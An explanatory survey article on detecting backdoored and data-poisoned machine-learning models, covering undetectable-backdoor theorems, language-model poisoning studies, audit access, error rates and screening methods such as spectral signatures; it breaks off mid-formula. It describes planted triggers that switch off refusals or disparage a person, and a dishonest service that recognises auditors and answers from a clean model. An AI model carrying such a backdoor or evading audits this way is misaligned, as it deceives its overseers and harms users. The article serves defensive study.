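# How well anomaly detectors, compliance audits and explainability tests detect poisoned AI models

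## Data poisoning and the checks meant to catch it

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam, and a chatbot learns from web text and from answers that people have rated. Anyone who can add examples to that data gains some influence over the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms.

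Early attackers often poisoned a model only to make it useless. For example, they could fill spam with the vocabulary of ordinary mail until the filter began to block legitimate messages. NIST calls this availability poisoning and says routine monitoring usually catches it, because the model gets worse at everything. A backdoor, or trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. It is harder to find because the model works as its buyer expects on all other inputs.

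In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The firm secretly arranges for a tiny change to the application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, to always produce an approval, and sells this knowledge to applicants. Suppose the trigger is a requested amount ending in 417 and a stated income ending in 883. If every combination of these digits were equally likely, one honest application in a million would contain the trigger by chance.

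Triggers in image classifiers have included a small patch of pixels and a pair of sunglasses, while those in language models have included a single word, a phrase, a writing style and the mention of a certain person.

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write it as an average over N test inputs that carry the trigger:

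ASR = (1/N) × Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here M(xᵢ) is the model's output on the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and F is 1 if the output counts as a success for the attacker and 0 otherwise. For free text, F can also fall between 0 and 1, such as a score for how insulting the answer is.

A backdoor's success rate means little without the rate of the same behavior on inputs that lack the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored language models as a test bed for detection methods. In their strongest attempt to switch off refusals in Google's Gemma-3-12B, the model complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but also with 45% when it was absent. In their strongest attempt to make Llama-3.3-70B disparage one named person, the rates were 100% with the trigger and 0% without it. The second backdoor is more specific to its trigger,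 which makes it harder to discover by accident.

### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can also leave the data alone and tamper with the model itself, by changing the training procedure or by editing the weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both this and data poisoning. The two attacks need different remedies. A developer who finds doctored loan records can delete them and retrain, but a bank that received doctored weights has to stop trusting its supplier.

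Most checks on a finished model cannot tell whether someone poisoned its training data or tampered with the training procedure or the weights. The link between 417, 883 and approval might come from hundreds of false loan records, an altered training procedure or a direct edit, and the weights contain no record of which it was. Fendley and colleagues therefore define the stealthiness of a poisoned model, meaning how well it escapes detectors, the same way for both routes, while the stealthiness of poisoned examples applies only to data poisoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a process model for investigations after an incident, lists attribution to training data among the techniques available only to an examiner who has the model's internals, its training data and the records of how it was made.

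A finding that a model has a backdoor is rarely evidence that anyone poisoned its data. Language models are a partial exception because they memorise some of their training text. Hughes and colleagues cite work that extracts poisoned examples directly from the weights, at least where the trigger is one fixed phrase.

### Why accuracy tests miss planted behaviour

Before putting the classifier to work, the bank would test it on held-out applications, meaning records that played no part in training. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that happen to carry the trigger, and n the number of inputs in a random test. One test input misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one hits is therefore

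1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million and n at 10,000, the chance is about 1%. The bank would need about 690,000 test applications for a 50% chance and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

Even when a test input happens to contain the trigger, the result may go unnoticed. One wrongful approval among 10,000 lowers the measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time already makes 500 mistakes in a sample of that size. If the applicant deserved the loan anyway, the approval doesn't count as a mistake at all. A larger test set contains more triggered inputs but also proportionally more ordinary errors, so the accuracy figure is no more informative. Goldwasser and colleagues state more generally that a backdoored classifier can match an honest one only if triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in the data. They also prove that some backdoors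 escape every efficient test.

The formula assumes that the trigger occurs in ordinary traffic, but the attacker may choose a string that no honest user would type, so that p is effectively zero. Other triggers are common. If the trigger is the mention of a famous person, a tester may hit it repeatedly, but a benchmark that marks answers as right or wrong will not detect an unfriendly tone.

For *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark first posted in 2024, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 22 language models during preference learning, the training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. They altered 3% or 5% of the pairs and used a short everyday question at the end of the prompt as the trigger. In four scenarios, the planted behaviour was to mention a certain entity, such as Tesla or Starbucks; in the other four, it was to give worse answers in some respect,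 such as helpfulness. They also trained a clean twin of each model by the same procedure and defined a stealthiness score as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two models when no trigger was present.

In general, the poisoned models stayed within 2% of their clean twins, but a model on which the attack fails also scores as stealthy. Yi-1.5-9b barely took up the planted mentions and still scored above 99%. Qwen-1.5-14b is better evidence of stealth because the attack worked on it. Averaged over the four entities, it mentioned the planted name about 82 percentage points more often than its twin when the trigger was present, and differed by only 0.7 points when it was absent. Some models deviated more. Llama-2-13b differed by 7 points on average and by 16 for Starbucks, and in a side experiment on helpfulness, Llama-2-7b differed by 9 to 21 points, depending on the training algorithm.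 Unlike these comparisons, an ordinary accuracy test does not target the exact behaviour the attacker planted or have a clean twin for reference.

Results were similar for the newer and larger set of models from Hughes and colleagues. Across four standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the mean accuracy of the backdoored models stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of matched clean models. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%, falling in models with planted compliance and rising in models with planted negativity. Hughes and colleagues reasonably suggest that defenders watch these scores for signs of tampering, but the shift is visible only in comparison with a matched clean model, which they say defenders can seldom count on having.

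None of this is specific to preference learning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) considers attackers who control text used at earlier stages, in initial training or fine-tuning, and also warns that typical evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor. A medical language model trained on planted misinformation, discussed again with the data-screening experiments, kept its benchmark scores too.

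### What each kind of check examines

Other checks look for the poison somewhere other than in the accuracy figure.

Anomaly detectors flag whatever differs statistically from what is expected. In training data, they look for examples unlike the rest. For the bank, that might be a cluster of approved loans with the same odd final digits. Some methods first train a model and then group the examples by their activations, the intermediate values that a network computes as it processes an input, because the poisoned examples may form a separate group. NIST notes that such screening works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data.

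Anomaly detectors search a finished model's weights and activations for traces of a backdoor. Some try to reconstruct the trigger by computing which small change to an input would reliably make the model give one particular answer. Others train a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, which can require thousands of examples of each. NIST notes that most of these methods come from work on image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. They are poorly suited to triggers based on meaning or style.

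An explainability test examines why a model gave a certain output. For a loan decision, an explanation method might estimate how much each field of the application contributed. If the last three digits of the requested amount contributed most, something is wrong. But on an application without the trigger, those digits have no effect, so an accurate explanation will not reveal the poisoning.

Behavioural audits are open-ended: people, or AI agents working for them, question the model, put it in unusual situations and follow up on anything strange. Because they choose inputs with a suspicion in mind, the spot-check formula for random tests applies to them only in part. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe that there are so many possible inputs that testers must use rules of thumb to decide which ones matter, and they list backdoors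 among the failures that such testing does not reliably find.

Compliance audits check a model or its developer against a law, standard or policy, mostly using documents, logs and outcome statistics. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Comparing the bank's approval rates for men and women would be useful, but a handful of bought approvals would not change those rates. Documents may help more if they record where the training data came from and who could change it.

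### Access

The checks an examiner can run depend on what access the developer grants. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability only to query the model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

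| Check | What it examines | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Individual training examples | The training data; for some methods also a model trained on it |
| Scanning of finished models | Weights and activations | White-box; for some methods also trusted clean data or a clean reference model |
| Explainability test | The grounds for particular outputs | Queries for the simplest methods, white-box for the rest |
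| Behavioural audit | Responses to chosen inputs | Queries at the least; white-box access and training data widen the search |
| Compliance audit | Documents, logs, outcome statistics | The developer's records; the model itself if the standard demands tests |

Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* counts the training data as part of white-box access, and Hughes and colleagues call methods that read a model's internals without its data "grey-box". For poisoning, separating access to weights from access to data, as Casper and colleagues do, is more useful because someone who downloads an open model gets the weights but usually not the data.

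According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access to the most advanced systems is often limited to queries and remains at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access and links each to a possible meaning of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model, but an auditor with only that access could not scan the weights or screen the training data.

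Fear of leaks explains some of the reluctance to give auditors full access to a model, but it is not a decisive reason to refuse. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement supports nearly every technique that full white-box access does.

Published detection methods often also assume that the defender knows something about the trigger, has a clean model of the same family, or has a trusted dataset. Hughes and colleagues list these assumptions and regard them as unrealistic. In their own tests, the defender has only the model's weights and knowledge of which behaviour to worry about.

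### Error rates and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned models (or examples) that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake. Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that the user picks. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without its false positive rate.

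The ROC-AUC is a common summary of a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Suppose three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

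ROC-AUC can mislead because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. For example, a detector might score 10% of clean models above every poisoned one and the other 90% below. Its ROC-AUC would be 0.90, but it would catch nothing at any false positive rate under 10%. A second detector might always recognise half of all backdoors and guess about the rest. Its ROC-AUC would be only 0.75, but it would find half the poisoned models without any false alarms, and most defenders would be better off with it.

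These figures are for the attacks tested in the experiment. An attacker who knows which check the defender will use and adapts to it may lower them considerably. NIST notes that the related field of defending models against manipulated inputs has a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

The share of a scanner's alarms that are genuine also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose a scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, and one in 1,000 models in a repository of 100,000 carries a backdoor. The scanner would flag 90 of the 100 poisoned models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged models would be poisoned. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

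The same scanner looks far better in laboratory tests. If half of the models in the test set have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms are correct. Experiments often use roughly balanced sets because they need enough poisoned models to measure the scanner's performance.

The scanner is still useful even though few of its alarms are genuine. A model that passes has about one chance in 9,500 of being poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan, and the flagged models form a shorter list for a more expensive check. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 24% of the models that failed both would be poisoned. The gain is smaller when two scanners look for similar signs in the same weights, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

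## What theory says can and cannot be detected

A proof can cover every detector, including those not yet invented, if its assumptions hold, whereas an experiment tests only particular detectors against particular backdoors. The best-known proofs in this field favour the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues, who devised the bank example, show that someone who controls a model's training can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. Other researchers have proved results that favour the defender, but they assume the defender has additional resources, such as a clean dataset or an input that contains the trigger.

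### Backdoors as a pair of algorithms

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The other, Activate, takes an input and the key and returns a slightly altered input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The bank's supplier would run Backdoor once, deliver the classifier, keep the key, and run Activate for each applicant who pays. If h is the backdoored classifier, x an application and k the key, then

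h(Activate(x, k)) = −h(x), where Activate(x, k) lies within a distance γ of x

Here +1 means approve, −1 means refuse, and γ limits how much the application may change. The change can differ between applications, so there may be no single fixed trigger for a scanner to reconstruct.

A backdoor is undetectable only in relation to some honest training algorithm, which they call Train. Suppose an examiner receives a model and has to decide whether it came from Train or from Backdoor. In statistical terms this is a hypothesis test, and its quality depends on the difference

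Pr(the test flags a model from Backdoor) − Pr(the test flags a model from Train)

A backdoor is undetectable if the detection rate minus the false positive rate is negligible for every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which works much like the length of a cryptographic key. The difference between the two rates is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse polynomial as n grows. Cryptographers call this standard computational indistinguishability and also use it to judge ciphers.

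The definition also limits the ROC-AUC of any efficient scanner. An examiner could train a clean model with Train and flag the suspect whenever the scanner gives it a higher score than the clean model. The chance of flagging a backdoored model is then the scanner's ROC-AUC, and the chance of flagging a clean one is 0.5. The ROC-AUC can therefore exceed 0.5 by only a negligible amount.

The definition describes what happens as n grows and gives no error rate for a model of a particular size. It also excludes slow tests, so an "undetectable" backdoor may leave a trace that would take an impractical amount of computing to find. However, it assumes the examiner knows which honest procedure the model should have come from, an advantage real defenders often lack.

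A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test with black-box access can detect it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test with white-box access can either. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker variant, in which the examiner sees only summary statistics such as the average error, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

### What the negative theorems cover

The black-box theorem shows that, whatever training algorithm the client asks for, a dishonest trainer can deliver a version with a backdoor that no efficient black-box test detects. The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The inputs must also contain more bits than the security parameter. Photographs easily meet this condition, but a short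 loan form may not.

Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An audit that relies on queries will therefore fail against such a backdoor, whichever queries the auditors choose. Reading the weights does not help them find a triggered input either, but it may show them that something is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the network, and they acknowledge that such a person might recognise it.

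This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. If the bank caught an applicant using the backdoor, it could not work out from that application how to alter another.

The white-box theorems are stronger but cover only two simple kinds of model. One is a random Fourier features network, which has a single hidden layer of cosine units. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can backdoor such a network undetectably, even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. The proof also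 requires that the classifier is never too close to undecided on a valid input.

The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Its hidden weights are again random. The proof assumes the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether someone has hidden a small group of fully interconnected points in a random network. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch this proof. The backdoor works in only one direction, turning refusals into approvals, which would be enough for the bank's supplier.

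In both white-box cases, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. He can even show the client these numbers afterwards, because no efficient test can distinguish them from properly drawn ones. Screening the training data would find nothing, because the data is not poisoned.

These theorems do not settle whether backdoors can be undetectable in modern deep networks, where training changes all the weights through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box results a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights would survive such training. They also leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can be non-replicable. Anyone who has seen a single triggered input can easily copy the ones they describe.

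The results also affect robustness certificates. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in such classifiers, no efficient test could tell a robust classifier from one that a small change can fool on every input.

### Dishonest trainers and poisoned data

All of these theorems assume that the attacker trains the model. An attacker who can only add false records to another company's dataset is weaker, because he cannot choose the random numbers or rewrite the network. He can affect the model only through honest training on those records.

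Goldwasser and colleagues say that their Backdoor procedure could in principle work by poisoning the data, but that spectral defences suggest this would probably be detectable. These defences look for a direction in which the activations of poisoned examples differ from those of the other examples. The claim rests on a defence that other researchers built, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove it. Even so, their theorems do not prove that poisoned data is impossible to find. A bank that trains its own model on purchased data has a better chance of detecting a backdoor than one that buys a finished model from a stranger.

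### The statistical trace of an effective attack

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a statistical test can detect some data poisoning by comparing a suspect labelled dataset with one known to be clean. The theorem covers classifiers with a finite list of labels and attackers who alter existing examples by adding a trigger and changing the label. It does not cover attackers who add new examples, such as invented loan records. It holds however much computing power the attacker has.

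The test uses conformal prediction, which attaches a guaranteed error rate to a classifier's guesses. For a new input, it scores how badly each label fits and compares that score with the scores of reference examples whose labels are known. A label's p-value is roughly the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly. Labels with a p-value above a threshold ε form the prediction set. If the new input and the reference examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

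Esfandiari and colleagues compute two prediction sets for the same input, one from the clean data and one from the suspect data, and flag the input if the sets have no label in common. Ordinary inputs should rarely be flagged. If the sets share no label, at least one of them must exclude the true label, which happens for at most 10% of inputs when ε is 5%. On a triggered input, an effective attack leads to a flag because the clean set excludes the attacker's label and the suspect set contains only that label.

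The theorem's guarantee applies to "effective" attacks, meaning those where the clean data make the attacker's label implausible and the poisoned data make every other label implausible. Detectability follows almost directly from this definition. An attack that makes the model only slightly favour the wrong label can succeed in practice without meeting the definition, so the guarantee does not cover it.

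Their experiments contain attacks of this kind. Esfandiari and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They put a small patch on a share of the training images and then ran the test on held-out images with and without the patch. These are some of the results with ε at 5%:

| Dataset | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
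|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 10.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test flagged far fewer clean images than the bound allows, and it missed few triggered images once the attack worked nearly every time. But on traffic signs with 0.01% poison, the attack succeeded on 88% of triggered images and the test missed 27.5% of them, so at least 15% of triggered images must have both fooled the model and gone undetected. The poison rates may also greatly understate how many different images the experimenters altered, because they chose images to patch at random in each pass through the data.

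In the CIFAR-10 row without any poison, both training sets were clean, yet the test flagged nearly 10% of the patched images. The patch alone apparently makes some photographs so odd that no label fits, so the test can raise an alarm even when nobody has tampered with the data.

Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that makes small changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, which carries no trigger. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, and the attack succeeded in 35% of them. With ε set to 15%, the test missed 9% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 3% of cases.

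To use this test, a defender needs a dataset known to be clean, a model trained on it, and at least one triggered input. The test best suits a company that kept a trusted copy of its data and wants to know whether later versions are safe. How much clean data the test requires is an open question. The guarantee against false alarms no longer holds if the inputs drift from the reference data, for instance if the bank starts to lend in another country.

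### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender without clean data might still examine each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study when this can work. An attacker starts with an honest function f and receives a randomly chosen input x* as the trigger. He then builds a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f on all except a share ε of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs but has no clean model for comparison.

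The positive results depend on the attacker not choosing the trigger. Honest functions can also have odd exceptions, so an attacker who saw the trigger before settling on f could give the honest function an exception on the trigger and then "backdoor" it by removing that exception. The defender could not tell whether the exception belonged to the honest function or the backdoored one, and could do no better than guess. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so these results apply to them only in part.

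For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c × V × ε)

where c stands for a factor that stays between two fixed constants and V is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures flexibility: it is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points in every way but never four.

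The defender does this by learning a replacement for the suspect function. He collects a small random sample of inputs with the function's outputs and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. He repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's own output, he raises the alarm. The samples have to be small so that most of them contain no input whose output the attacker has changed.

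If the attacker changes one answer in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, about 18% of which would contain a changed answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time if the procedure is repeated often enough. With a VC dimension of 100,000, the proof guarantees no better than chance. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so the proof guarantees nothing useful for large models unless the attacker changes an extremely small share of answers.

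A rarer trigger is harder to find with accuracy tests, but here rarity helps the defender. An attacker who can change only very few answers has to build a very irregular function, and a replacement learned from ordinary inputs will not reproduce the irregularity.

The general method takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use in practice. But Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class, provided ε is small enough.

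Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much quicker check. The defender counts how many questions the tree asks before answering and raises the alarm if there are too many. Suppose that all combinations of yes and no are equally likely, that the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and that the attacker may change its output for at most one input in a trillion. A random input then has a less than 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions. But to single out so few inputs, the honest and the backdoored tree together must ask at least 40 questions about the trigger. The honest tree almost never asks 20 of them, so the backdoored tree almost always asks more than 20. An alarm at 20 questions would have a false positive rate below 0.1% and miss fewer than 0.1% of triggers. The proof does not cover real loan applications, which are not spread evenly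 over all combinations of answers.

Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker may use any Boolean circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at detecting a trigger. They assume one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an attacker who writes the network himself could hide a trigger from a defender who has both the weights and the triggered input.

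This is consistent with the conformal test, because that test's user has labels from a trusted source, while in the game every label comes from the suspect function. Networks trained in the normal way on poisoned data may still be easier to defend than deliberately scrambled ones. Christiano and colleagues name the question as an open problem even for shallow circuits.

### Services that can answer auditors dishonestly

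The black-box definition assumes, in auditors' favour, that their queries reach the same function that customers use. A dishonest remote service can violate this assumption. If it can recognise the auditor, by an account name or by the style of the questions, it can answer from a clean model and keep the backdoored one for everybody else. No number of queries will then reveal the backdoor, and the provider needs no cryptography to hide it. The auditor has to make the queries look like a customer's or obtain proof that the audited model is the one customers use.

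A service can also give false reasons for its decisions. Suppose it refuses an applicant because of her address but gives her income of $30,000 as the reason. An auditor cannot refute this from one decision, because a rule that refuses everyone below $31,000 would give the same answer. The auditor needs at least a second decision that conflicts with the first, such as an approval for an applicant who earns $25,000 and otherwise differs only in address.

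Comparisons of this sort work only if the service has to stick to one rule of limited complexity. If its model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, honest-looking decisions on 1,000 audited applications do not rule out any behaviour on the others. A provider that knows in advance which applications the auditor will submit can prepare good answers for those. An auditor who picks applications at random and in secret can still estimate how often the service misbehaves, but will probably miss misbehaviour that has a rare trigger unless the sample is very large.

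### Remedies that need no detection

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender may do better to prevent them or make them harmless. One way to prevent them is verified training, in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that he ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The client can check this proof with far less work than the training took. Because the white-box backdoors tamper only with random numbers, the proof must cover those numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to arrange this: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that he drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

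Verified training requires considerably more work from the trainer than ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues think a more serious limitation is that the method suits a client who needs only computing power and already knows which algorithm to run. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise has no agreed procedure to verify. Verified training also doesn't check the data, so a model trained correctly on poisoned records would still pass.

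Clients could also train the delivered model a little further on their own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is unreliable, because any neural network has an equivalent of similar size whose weights do not change under gradient descent, and a dishonest supplier could deliver that version. However, a client who noticed that further training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

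Input smoothing makes backdoors harmless when the model runs. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the bank varied the requested amount by a few hundred dollars, the last three digits would differ in nearly every copy, while a decision made without the backdoor would hardly change.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds for models whose output lies between −1 and 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each of the d numbers that make up the input. Then

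change in the smoothed output ≤ (3.84 / σ) × distance between the two inputs

added average error ≤ 2 × L × σ × √d

where L is the most that the correct answer can change per unit of distance. The limit on the change in output holds for any model, however malicious its maker. The limit on the added error assumes that the correct answer varies smoothly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region.

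Increasing σ lowers the bound on the backdoor's effect but raises the bound on the added error. If the backdoor shifts the input by a distance of 1 and σ is 16, the smoothed output can change by at most 0.24, too little to turn a clear refusal into an approval. But if the input consists of 100 numbers, the added error can reach 320 × L. To keep it below 0.1, L must be no more than about 0.0003, so the correct answer has to stay nearly constant over distances more than a hundred times larger than the shift. This is a worst case, and Goldwasser and colleagues point to experiments by others in which smoothed image classifiers remained accurate. The client can also measure the loss of accuracy before relying on the method.

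Smoothing also slows the model. By the bound in the proof, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs of the model for each input, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 74,000. The user also has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level in advance can defeat the defence.

Christiano and colleagues describe a related approach by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in which the defender queries the suspect model and computes a replacement answer that is accurate on average, without trying to decide whether the input contains a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues have efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for one further class they can construct an entire clean model. Large neural networks do not in general belong to any of these classes.

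## Experiments on screening training data for anomalies

The conformal test described above compares a suspect dataset with a clean one. Many developers have no clean copy, so most detectors compare the examples in a single dataset with each other. These detectors all assume that poisoned examples differ measurably from the rest, and they vary mainly in what they measure. One advantage of screening over checks on a finished model is that, if it works, the developer never deploys a backdoored model.

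### Outlier and density tests

The simplest detectors treat each example as a point in space, with one coordinate per measured feature, and look for points that lie far from the others. Density tests measure how crowded each point's surroundings are. Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours, while DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and treats the rest as outliers. Isolation Forest cuts the space at random places and looks for points that take fewer cuts to separate from the rest.

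These methods work only if each poisoned example is unusual on its own, and the bank's false loan records may not be. A requested amount of $12,417 is no more unusual than one of $12,350. The records are suspicious only as a group, because all those with the same final digits are approvals.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, tried such methods on a planning assistant for military drones and robots. They did not screen training data. The assistant's language model looks up rules in a store of 60 policy rules, to which they added between 1 and 20 false ones. LOF and DBSCAN classed the false rules as normal. Isolation Forest reached an F1 score of 0.703, and K-Means, which sorts points into a fixed number of groups, reached 0.684. The F1 score combines recall, which is another name for the detection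 rate, with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 70% precision and 70% recall would score 0.70. Solanki and colleagues report that their own detector, which relies on the rules falling into three categories, kept every false rule from reaching the model. However, they tested it on an attack they designed, and training sets rarely divide so clearly into categories.

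### Activation clustering

Activation clustering can find poisoned records that look ordinary, because it examines how a trained model processes them. The defender trains a model on the whole dataset, including any poisoned records, then runs every training example through it and records the activations, usually those of the last layer before the output. For each label, the defender compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups. If one group is much smaller or much more tightly packed than the other, the defender removes it and trains a new model on the remaining data.

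The method assumes that the model reaches the same label in two different ways. It approves most applicants because of their income but approves those with 417 and 883 because of the digits, so the two kinds of approval should produce different activations. However, an algorithm set to find two groups always returns two, even from clean data. Photographs of one traffic sign might split into daytime and night-time pictures, for example. The defender therefore needs a rule for when a group is suspiciously small, and the right rule may differ between datasets.

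CUBE, a 2022 detector for language models, looks for unusual clusters in the model's internal activations. Fendley and colleagues report that it worked well in a study that used writing style as the trigger but had little or no effect in two others.

In one of those two, the poisoned examples had correct labels. Several detectors rely on a mismatch between an example's content and its label, so they do poorly when there is none. Attacks with correct labels also need more poisoned examples, which helps the defender a little because there are more to find. In one study that Fendley and colleagues cite, such an attack needed to poison 1.5% of the training data to succeed 90% of the time, about ten times the 0.145% needed with false labels.

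### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, introduced a detector that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. It also begins with a model trained on the suspect data. For each label, the defender then

1. collects the representation h of every example, meaning its activations at a chosen layer;
2. subtracts the average representation h̄ of that label;
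3. finds the direction v along which the centred representations vary most, called the top singular vector;
4. scores each example by its squared projection onto that direction;
5. removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model.

The score is

score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the method assumes that the trigger gives poisoned examples a common feature. As the model learns to connect the trigger with the attacker's label, its representations of poisoned examples become more like each other than like those of clean examples, which creates a dominant direction that separates the two groups.

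Whether that direction dominates depends on how much poison there is. Suppose a share ε of one class is poisoned, and the poisoned examples lie on average a distance Δ from the clean ones. The poison then adds

ε × (1 − ε) × Δ²

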